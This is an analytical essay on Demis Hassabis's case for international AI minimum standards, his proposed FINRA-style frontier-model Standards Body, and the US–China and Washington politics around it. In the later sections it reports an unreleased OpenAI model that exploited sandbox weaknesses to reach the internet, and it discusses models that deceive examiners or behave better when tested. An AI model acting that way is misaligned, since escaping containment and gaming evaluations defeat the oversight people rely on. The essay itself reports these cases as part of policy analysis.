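# Demis Hassabis on geopolitics, US–China competition and international minimum standards for AI

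## Why does Hassabis say AI needs international minimum standards?

Demis Hassabis is a British scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and kept him in charge. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He developed his case for international rules on AI in interviews and talks before then, while he still ran one of the few companies such rules would mainly apply to.

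Hassabis's career goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in the industry use the term loosely, but he defines it strictly as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, that his test is whether an AI could have arrived at general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. Before anyone builds such a system, he wants countries to agree on international minimum standards, a basic set of safety rules for building and deploying AI that all of them would accept, whatever else they disagree on. Governments could still regulate more strictly at home.

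### The cross-border argument

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (August 2024), Hassabis argued that because AI is digital, a system that a company releases in one country will not stay there. At the SXSW festival in London on 2 June 2025, he added that many countries research AI, build data centres or host the technology, so "for anything to be meaningful" there has to be some international cooperation, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*.

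AI is used across borders, so a country can suffer harm from a system its own laws don't cover. No single government can prevent others from building a dangerous system either, because development is also spread across countries. This suggests that restraint by one company or country achieves little unless the others accept a common minimum, since someone else may release the system it held back.

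Competition makes this worse. In a conversation at Stanford University published in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis described the leading AI companies as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies have each finished a model and could spend three more months testing it. Both would rather that both test than that neither does. But a company that skips the tests gains customers if its rival tests, and avoids losing them if its rival doesn't, so both skip. Hassabis sees the same dilemma between the US and China. If every developer had to test, none would lose ground by doing so. But the rule would have to cover every developer that could profit from ignoring it, and those developers are in more than one country.

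### Misuse and loss of control

The argument matters because of two dangers that Hassabis has named since at least 2024. The first is misuse. AI is a dual-purpose technology, and the people he calls bad actors, from individuals to "rogue nations", could use it to do harm. He told Perrigo, for example, that a system that can find cures could find toxins if its goal were inverted. It is difficult to give honest researchers access while denying it to everyone else, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them, make this harder. On the 2024 podcast, he observed that a company can cut off a user who abuses a proprietary model but cannot recall a model it has published, and he suggested that laboratories might publish only models about a year behind the best.

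The other danger comes from the AI systems themselves. Greater autonomy makes them more useful but also more likely to do things "that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them", Hassabis said in a Bloomberg interview quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. The engineering problem is to understand these systems, keep them under human control and build guardrails that a highly capable, self-improving system cannot move.

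Hassabis told Perrigo that the danger is significant, but that eminent researchers disagree about it, which he took as a sign that nobody can yet quantify it. He was more optimistic on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". In his view, researchers can probably solve the problem, but a race between rival projects may not leave them enough time, so technical safety depends partly on diplomacy.

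### What he said between 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 Hassabis said the world would need international cooperation on safety and on norms for deployment. For domestic law, however, he advised governments to update their existing rules for fields such as health and transport, test the most capable systems, and wait perhaps a couple of years, until the risks were clearer, before regulating further.

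Hassabis was gloomier by February 2025, when he told Axios (2025) at an AI summit in Paris that rules work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was becoming harder to reach. "Just look at climate," he said. He proposed no specific way to achieve cooperation beyond involving governments, companies, academics and civil society. Two months later he told Perrigo that international standards and cooperation were what kept him up at night, with AGI perhaps five to ten years away. In the same interview he doubted that countries would act together on climate quickly enough to matter. He looked to technology, including AI, to solve that problem instead, but he has offered no such substitute for cooperation on AI.

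At SXSW that June he called cooperation "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". In February 2026, at the next summit in India, he told Bloomberg that existing institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a London event that spring where he again asked for more international coordination on safety and again called it very hard to get. At Stanford he said the race dynamic had to change "urgently" and that AGI was now likely around 2030, give or take a year.

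The cross-border premise, the two dangers and the pessimism about geopolitics hardly changed in those two years, but the deadline came closer and Hassabis seems to have asked for less. In April 2025 he wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. In Davos nine months later he spoke of "minimum safety standards for deployment", and in India of some cooperation "or maybe at least minimum standards", again for deployment. The wording of live interviews is only weak evidence of a change in his position. However, a rule that applies only at deployment would not cover a model that a company is still training or using internally, and a system could escape its developers' control during either.

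### A pause, if others pause too

Hassabis has also supported slowing down before AGI if others do the same. At Davos he said a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast implied might be good, so that society could get the transition right, "but that would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic, replied that he would also like more time, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach.

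Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in Davos on 20 January 2026. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he described an international institution for the last steps towards AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, but conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". He had also favoured the CERN model on the 2024 podcast. At Stanford he said that such a laboratory might have taken ten years longer to deliver AGI, and that he would have accepted the delay because specialised systems like AlphaFold could have brought medical and scientific benefits in the meantime.

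So he does not value speed for its own sake. But his conditional offer commits him to nothing until someone can get the others to stop and verify that they have. He did not explain in any of these statements how that would happen.

### The AI summits

The closest thing to a venue for such an agreement is a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on identifying shared risks. Seoul followed in 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Hassabis values these meetings because they bring political decision-makers and technologists together.

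Their results have been limited. In Paris, 58 countries by The Star's count, including China, France and India, backed a declaration calling for closer coordination on AI governance. The US and the UK declined to sign, and US vice-president JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector". According to Axios, critics had already complained that the text contained no enforceable commitments.

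The New Delhi summit produced wider agreement, with 86 countries, including the US and China, and two international organisations signing its declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration included no concrete commitments. Leading AI companies separately made voluntary promises to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages, but neither promise sets a safety threshold. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight in his speech, as Nolan reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

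### Do partial standards achieve nothing?

Hassabis told Axios that rules work only if most nations agree to them. If he is right, and most nations will agree only to texts that contain no rules, the outlook is bleak. But his premises support only the weaker claim that partial standards do less than universal ones. Partial standards may still do some good, depending on the danger and on who stays outside them.

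His claim comes closest to the truth for misuse. A person who wants help making a toxin needs only one capable system without safeguards, so if nine leading developers install them and a tenth does not, he can use the tenth's system. The nine developers' safeguards still help if that system is weaker. Hassabis judged in April 2025 that open-weight models were "pretty good", though perhaps not quite as good as the best proprietary ones. On that estimate, safeguards on the best proprietary models alone would give defenders some extra time to prepare, but probably not much.

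Loss of control is different because a company that tests its own system properly lowers the danger from that system whatever its competitors do, and each further company that does the same lowers the total. But if a standard is so burdensome that careless developers overtake careful ones, partial adoption could leave everyone worse off. A long pause might decide who leads, while a few weeks of testing would hardly matter. This may be why Hassabis makes a pause conditional on others pausing too, yet proposed in July 2026, as Semafor reported, that the US set up a testing body as a first step.

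The number of signatories is also a poor measure of agreement. Most countries build no frontier models, the most capable of their time, while the US and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A short list of rules that both accepted would cover far more of the danger than the Paris declaration could without the US. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but it imposed no requirements. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi meeting, predicted little progress there on international governance. It described smaller and regional gatherings as more promising, which makes sense only if agreement among some countries is worth having.

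### What would the standards contain?

For most of this period Hassabis said far more about the need for standards than about their content. He was most specific in the 2024 podcast, where he said the field lacked good tests for dangerous capabilities. He ranked deception first, because a system able to deceive its examiners could undermine every other test. He also wanted tests for a system's ability to act independently and to copy itself. In public statements over the next year and a half, he mostly named areas that standards should cover. He did not say what result would fail a model, who would run the tests, or what would happen to a country that ignored the standards.

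At Stanford he explained the vagueness by saying that leading scientists would "definitely" not agree on a short list of checks, because the science is unsettled and can't keep up with AI's progress. He said a rule written two years earlier would almost certainly have been wrong, so regulation has to be light and quick to change, and the leading companies have to supply information on the latest developments.

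That is a fair objection to detailed legislation, but it creates a problem for his proposal. Agreements among many governments are slow to negotiate and amend, so a standard that needs frequent revision is especially hard to include in one. A common minimum could avoid this problem by fixing only a procedure, such as requiring an independent body to test every frontier model before release, and leaving the tests to experts who can update them. Hassabis had not said in public that he meant this. He told the Stanford audience that he had some ideas and would probably talk about them later in the year.

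## How would the standards body he proposed in July 2026 work?

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a Standards Body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers.

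According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches daily trading for manipulation and settles disputes. Its members fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. Such a body, usually called a self-regulatory organisation, can pay industry salaries and revise its rules without waiting for a legislature, which fits Hassabis's view that AI regulation has to change quickly.

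### The June restrictions

Hassabis had been working on the plan for months when events in June 2026 gave him an opening. At the start of that month, the White House issued an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The think tank CEPA reports that the government also began a classified benchmarking process that month, in addition to the evaluations a Commerce Department centre was already running.

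The government soon went beyond requests and used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules or procedures, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

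Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown was "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers had learned that the government could block a model, but not what they had to do to get it cleared. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by 2 July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies. Voluntary testing was therefore already under discussion when Hassabis published his essay, which proposed a permanent institution to do the testing and a way to make it compulsory.

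### One model's path through the process

After training a new model, a company would run it on a set of benchmarks, standard tests of capability for which the Standards Body has set thresholds. A model that reaches the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt from the process.

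The Standards Body would encourage a Frontier Lab to publish model cards (documents with a model's technical details), maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. The lab would also share its model for review, voluntarily at first, "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab that gave examiners a week to test its model before release would still be complying. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead gave the period as at least 30 days.

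They would test what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also test agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. Hassabis wanted the assessments to check some development practices too, such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models reason in text that people can read. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government's research centres, would help with tests related to national security.

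During the voluntary stage, a company whose model did badly could still release it. Hassabis wrote that once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", frontier models from any country would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the US market. Labs would also work with the Standards Body to deal with critical vulnerabilities discovered after release.

The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter to begin with. The Standards Body would retire a benchmark once it was out of date or saturated, meaning that the best models all scored too close to the top to be distinguished. It would write its first tests in consultation with the labs and later develop held-out tests, which the labs had not seen. If a lab knows a test, it can train its model on similar material, deliberately or not, and a good score may then reflect only that training. Hassabis also wanted the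 body to encourage independent auditors who could help with assessments.

The design sets out a procedure rather than a list of checks, so it largely avoids the difficulty he had described at Stanford. But he still did not say what result would mean a model had failed, and this will be hardest to judge when a model is both very useful and somewhat dangerous.

### The board, the money and the power to slow down

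In the essay, Hassabis asked for a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that the board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, alongside people from industry and government. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire first-rate researchers and pay for a lot of computing power.

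The Standards Body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis mentions this in only part of a sentence in the essay, but it is the closest he has come to explaining how the labs could escape their prisoners' dilemma. A lab might slow down if a body it trusted could confirm that its rivals were slowing down too.

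He did not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or whether a lab could refuse. Compliance would also be harder to verify than in ordinary testing, because an examiner who receives a finished model shortly before release learns little about what the lab is training next. Policing a slowdown would require access to training runs and computing facilities that the rest of the plan doesn't provide. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, so the body would probably need government backing for a slowdown more than for anything else it did.

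### Amodei's aviation model

About a month before Hassabis's essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a framework based on the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of aviation, SiliconANGLE reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the two plans and a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block dangerous models from the start, whereas Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews.

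Amodei's version is stronger in theory, since a company that expects to fail a voluntary test can decline to take it. But Congress would probably have to create such an agency, while companies can start sharing models with a voluntary body as soon as it exists. Kahn called Hassabis's approach politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly said it did not want a licensing regime for AI. However, a rule that no frontier model may enter the US market until it passes a test is effectively a licensing regime. Hassabis's plan postpones the argument over licensing until the tests have a track record. That may be the best available tactic, though someone will still have to win the argument eventually.

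The two camps were not far apart in July. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent".

### Support and objections

Other rivals were nearly as supportive. Kahn listed endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, as well as Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box. Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

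So much approval from the companies the body would regulate is a reason for suspicion. Technology analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap", and Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation was not viable and would necessarily produce conflicts of interest. FINRA's record partly supports them. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

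Hassabis's safeguards against capture are federal oversight and independent board members, both of which FINRA already has. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy specialists, two of them former government AI officials, pointed out that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, yet critics still worry about the public governors' own conflicts of interest. The specialists compared industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The problem could be worse in AI, where a handful of labs would supply most of the budget and losing any one would hurt. They proposed that neutral money pay for writing the standards and industry money pay for shared testing equipment. This would preserve Hassabis's main source of funds while keeping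 the labs from paying the people who set the safety standards.

They also doubted that anyone can yet measure what the body would need to measure. There is no settled science of frontier assessment, and a certificate may not hold if the system later changes. Quarterly revision, held-out tests and work on vulnerabilities after release are sensible responses and would probably catch many known dangers. These measures would be less effective against a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, so Hassabis's interest in deception and readable reasoning matters.

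If the Standards Body raises its entry threshold as the best models improve, a model that needed testing one year could be exempt the next, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. A system specialised in biology might also be dangerous without reaching thresholds meant for general ability. The body could solve both problems by adding fixed thresholds for particular dangers, but Hassabis did not propose this.

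Testing before release also comes too late for some failures of control. Kahn described a case OpenAI disclosed in July. An unreleased model under internal testing received conflicting instructions about where to post a result. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox meant to keep it off the wider internet, then posted the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. A review in the month before launch would not have prevented this, because the model was already running inside the company.

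Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, objected to the voluntary start. He understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis wrote only that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the protocol worked. He gave no date and did not say who would judge whether it worked. The labs would help to write the early tests, and some might find reasons to keep calling those tests unready. In the meantime, Hassabis was relying partly on prestige to attract companies. He told Axios that being classed as a frontier developer would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have".

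Smaller companies have a different complaint. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require, as Axios noted, but most startups and open-source developers do not. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

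The exemption for non-frontier models answers much of this objection, since a company far behind the leaders would have no obligations to the Standards Body. It does not help a small company once its model crosses the threshold. Developers of open-weight models would also struggle with the duty to deal with vulnerabilities after release, because they cannot recall what they have published. Hassabis would probably reply that this is why such models need testing before release. He warned Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities.

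### What happened in Washington

Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials before publishing the proposal. "The noises I've been hearing are very positive," he told Axios of his talks with the administration. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan similar to Hassabis's, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The SEC would oversee the new body because, as Kahn explained, it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but it stalled in August.

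Public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped to stop it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of later reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a body that originated in Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days earlier Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, had supported the call. Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

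The planned body is called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. In September the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, as 李 reported, and did not expect its first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-weight developers. This plan falls well short of Hassabis's proposal. Without a federal overseer, the body would lack what distinguishes FINRA from a trade association, and nobody could make its standards a condition of entering the US market. By early December neither the three companies nor the White House had announced the launch of any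 such body.

The administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

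In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis argued for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under White House control. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials had recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A Standards Body with its own budget and an independent majority on its board would be harder to pressure in this way.

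The accord does have deadlines. After its signatories met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, the White House said they would hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed new regulation. But the companies would hire their own auditors, much as borrowers hire the agencies that rate their debt, and the accord has no equivalent of the mandatory test that Hassabis wanted every frontier model to pass eventually.

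## Could his plan work while the US and China compete?

The September accord binds only the six companies that signed it, all of them American. Hassabis's own plan reached further, because every frontier model sold in the US would eventually have to pass the tests, wherever its developer was based. But that rule would cover only one market, and whether it could become an international minimum depends above all on China, whose labs are the American labs' closest rivals.

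### What Hassabis has said about Chinese labs

Hassabis said on a CNBC podcast in January 2026, when he still ran Google DeepMind, that Chinese AI models may be "only a matter of months behind" Western ones. *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (Gülen, 2026) reported that he thought they were closer than people had expected a year or two earlier. His examples included the technology giant Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

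He was less impressed by their originality. According to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he blamed the lack of Chinese scientific breakthroughs on mindset rather than talent or hardware. He also said inventing something is "100 times harder" than copying it, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), an unofficial summary of the interview.

Hassabis does not appear to have taken a clear public position on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. His remark about mindset suggests he doesn't think a chip shortage is the main thing holding Chinese labs back, but he could still support the controls. In June 2026 he and Amodei urged leaders at the G7 summit in France to back a US-led effort on AI rules. The request for coordinated limits on chip exports to China came from Amodei, according to Quartz (2026).

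Hassabis has been much clearer about the effects of rivalry. In February 2025 he argued that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In his July 2026 essay, he described an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outpacing scientists' understanding of the technology.

An American body could address the commercial part of that race, which may be the larger part, without China's help. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observed that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, even though the strongest pressure seems to come from one another.

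Hassabis's view of Chinese labs also weakens the argument that any American caution would give China the lead. A review of up to 30 days would leave most of a several-month lead intact. And if Chinese labs advance mainly by following others, they would have less to follow when the leaders slowed down. But a year-long slowdown could use up the whole lead even if Chinese labs never invented anything. The US could therefore introduce testing on its own, but it would probably want an agreement with China before a long pause.

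### A Chinese company that wants American customers

Hassabis wrote that the framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". A Chinese company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to American businesses can ignore the Standards Body while testing is voluntary. Once testing becomes compulsory, the company has to submit its model or give up those customers.

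ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that access to the US market was the only motive Hassabis had offered foreign developers. The threat of losing that access would give companies with large American sales a strong reason to take the test, but not companies that sell mostly in China or South-East Asia.

Even a willing Chinese company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a body that works with American national-security agencies, and the Chinese government might forbid it. Examiners could test the model over the internet without taking a copy, which would reassure the company but make hidden behaviour harder to detect. The company would also want a guarantee that passing would secure entry, but it might not believe one after watching the US government freeze Anthropic's models overnight.

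If the company did take part, the rule would still govern only what it sold in America. The company could add safeguards to the American version and leave them out elsewhere, and anyone planning an attack would use the version without them. Some companies would probably find it cheaper to maintain one safe version for every market. But safeguards such as filters on questions about weapons are fairly easy to switch on and off by country, so the Standards Body couldn't count on companies doing this.

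The rule might also fail to cover Chinese models. If the entry threshold rose with the best American systems, a Chinese model several months behind could fall below it.

### An open-weight model published in China

The company could instead publish its model's parameters. US law could then stop American cloud providers from hosting the model and American businesses from building products on it, but it could not stop someone in a third country from downloading the model and using it to attack an American hospital. The company might also have no US sales to lose. Hassabis's case for international standards began with dangers that cross borders, but his plan does not directly address this one.

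He thinks the danger is close. In July 2026 he told Axios that the AI-driven cyber risks already visible were "warning shots", and the 18-month period in his forecast about the danger of open models ends in January 2028. Even if the Standards Body had opened by the end of 2026, as he wanted, it would have had only about a year before then to show that its tests worked and make them compulsory. Compulsory American tests would still not have covered models published in China.

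Testing could also give advance warning of dangerous abilities. Hassabis stressed to Axios that the risks would also come from the major labs' more powerful proprietary models, which the Standards Body could examine. If a dangerous ability appears in American models first and reaches Chinese open-weight models several months later, software companies could use those months to fix vulnerabilities, and governments could tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA. For this to work, the findings would have to reach the people responsible for defence, including those outside the US. Hassabis did not say whether the Standards Body would share its results with them. The warning would also get shorter as Chinese labs caught up.

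Only the Chinese government could reliably stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. It has a security reason to do so, because criminals could use the model against China, but it also has a commercial reason not to. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby described a major speech in which President Xi Jinping set out a plan to make China the world's top AI provider. Mallaby compared the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Free models are a good way to win users, so restricting their publication would hinder that plan.

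### Can American rules become international ones?

In 2025 Hassabis said that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them, but in 2026 he asked the United States to go first. He sees these positions as compatible, describing the American effort as "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" that would ideally spur other countries to reach a consensus. This is reasonable, since countries may find it easier to adopt tests that already work than to design them together from nothing. However, he did not explain what would persuade other governments to join.

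One possible answer is a US-led forum where "the different democratic countries" could work on safety standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said governments and companies had discussed the idea at the G7 lunch on 17 June. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that taking part would help countries keep their access to frontier models. The offer had obvious appeal five days after the US export-control order against Anthropic. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was open to American leadership, according to Quartz, but the lunch produced nothing concrete.

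Such a bargain might spread standards quickly among America's allies. It would do little to attract China, which has capable models of its own and would not qualify as a democratic member. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries. Although he spoke a month before Hassabis published his essay, his proposal is a good indication of how China would respond to an American body. ITPro cited the proposal when it questioned why China would heed such a body.

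The objection is convincing about obedience, but China could reject the Standards Body's authority and still test its own models for the same dangers. On 16 July, two days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argued that both governments appeared to be exploring guardrails, especially to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors. General statements of concern are easy to make, and Xi's is weak evidence that China would restrict its own companies. It at least suggests that the two governments have a shared interest to negotiate about.

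### Mallaby's case for talking to China

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours for his biography, *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby's own views on China go further than anything Hassabis has said in public. After a visit to China in 2026, Mallaby argued in The New York Times that the US chip controls had failed. According to The Wire China, he wanted the two countries to reach an agreement on AI safety, as the US and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. In Trumponomics' *Why the US Must Engage China on AI Safety*, he also argued that ignoring safety talks becomes riskier for the US as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

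Hassabis's plan might have to change to resemble nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits as equals, and each remained responsible for its own weapons. The Soviet Union never submitted its missiles to an American regulator. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an American body and a Chinese one would each test their own country's models against an agreed list of dangers. The Standards Body could be the American one. The two sides could share the list and the thresholds but probably not the test questions, because some would contain dangerous information.

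Verification would be the hardest part. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government could have one model tested and secretly use another. An agreement limited to models offered to the public would be easier to check, since each side could buy access to the other's models or download them, then run its own tests. Such an agreement would cover much of the danger from misuse, but not systems that a lab or an army keeps to itself.

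Mallaby has also suggested that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilising. In a Foreign Affairs interview republished by the Council on Foreign Relations, he noted that the only use of atomic bombs in war came while the US had a monopoly on them. This is one historical case, and the reasoning depends on governments fearing retaliation. It doesn't apply to the dangers Hassabis wants standards to address, which are an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model and a system that has escaped its developers' control.

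The Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were weighing official talks, according to The Wire China. By September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### Trump and the missing first step

The US may be a more immediate obstacle than China, because Hassabis's plan requires the US to go first. After the G7 lunch, Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful with it, but we're leading China". By September he was more dismissive, posting that the only guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

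His officials took a similar position abroad. In New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios had told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in the BBC's *Urgent research needed to tackle AI threats, says Google AI boss*. On 1 September the US, which chaired the G20 group of large economies that year, set out its position that members should create no new institutions to govern AI. Stan (2026) noted in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington was opposing any body that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred.

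These statements do not rule out the first stage of Hassabis's plan, because a government can support a domestic testing body and reject a global one. But they make it hard to see the US government promoting the second stage. Hassabis argued for starting in America because of the country's economic and technical standing. American companies and the American market have that standing, but the US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

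### Burnham's Manchester compact

Britain is now trying to start with an international agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, said in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to broker one. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the country as an honest broker.

On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee that controlling AI would be the main goal of the presidency. He wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027. His principles include human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The compact would also call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham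 Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

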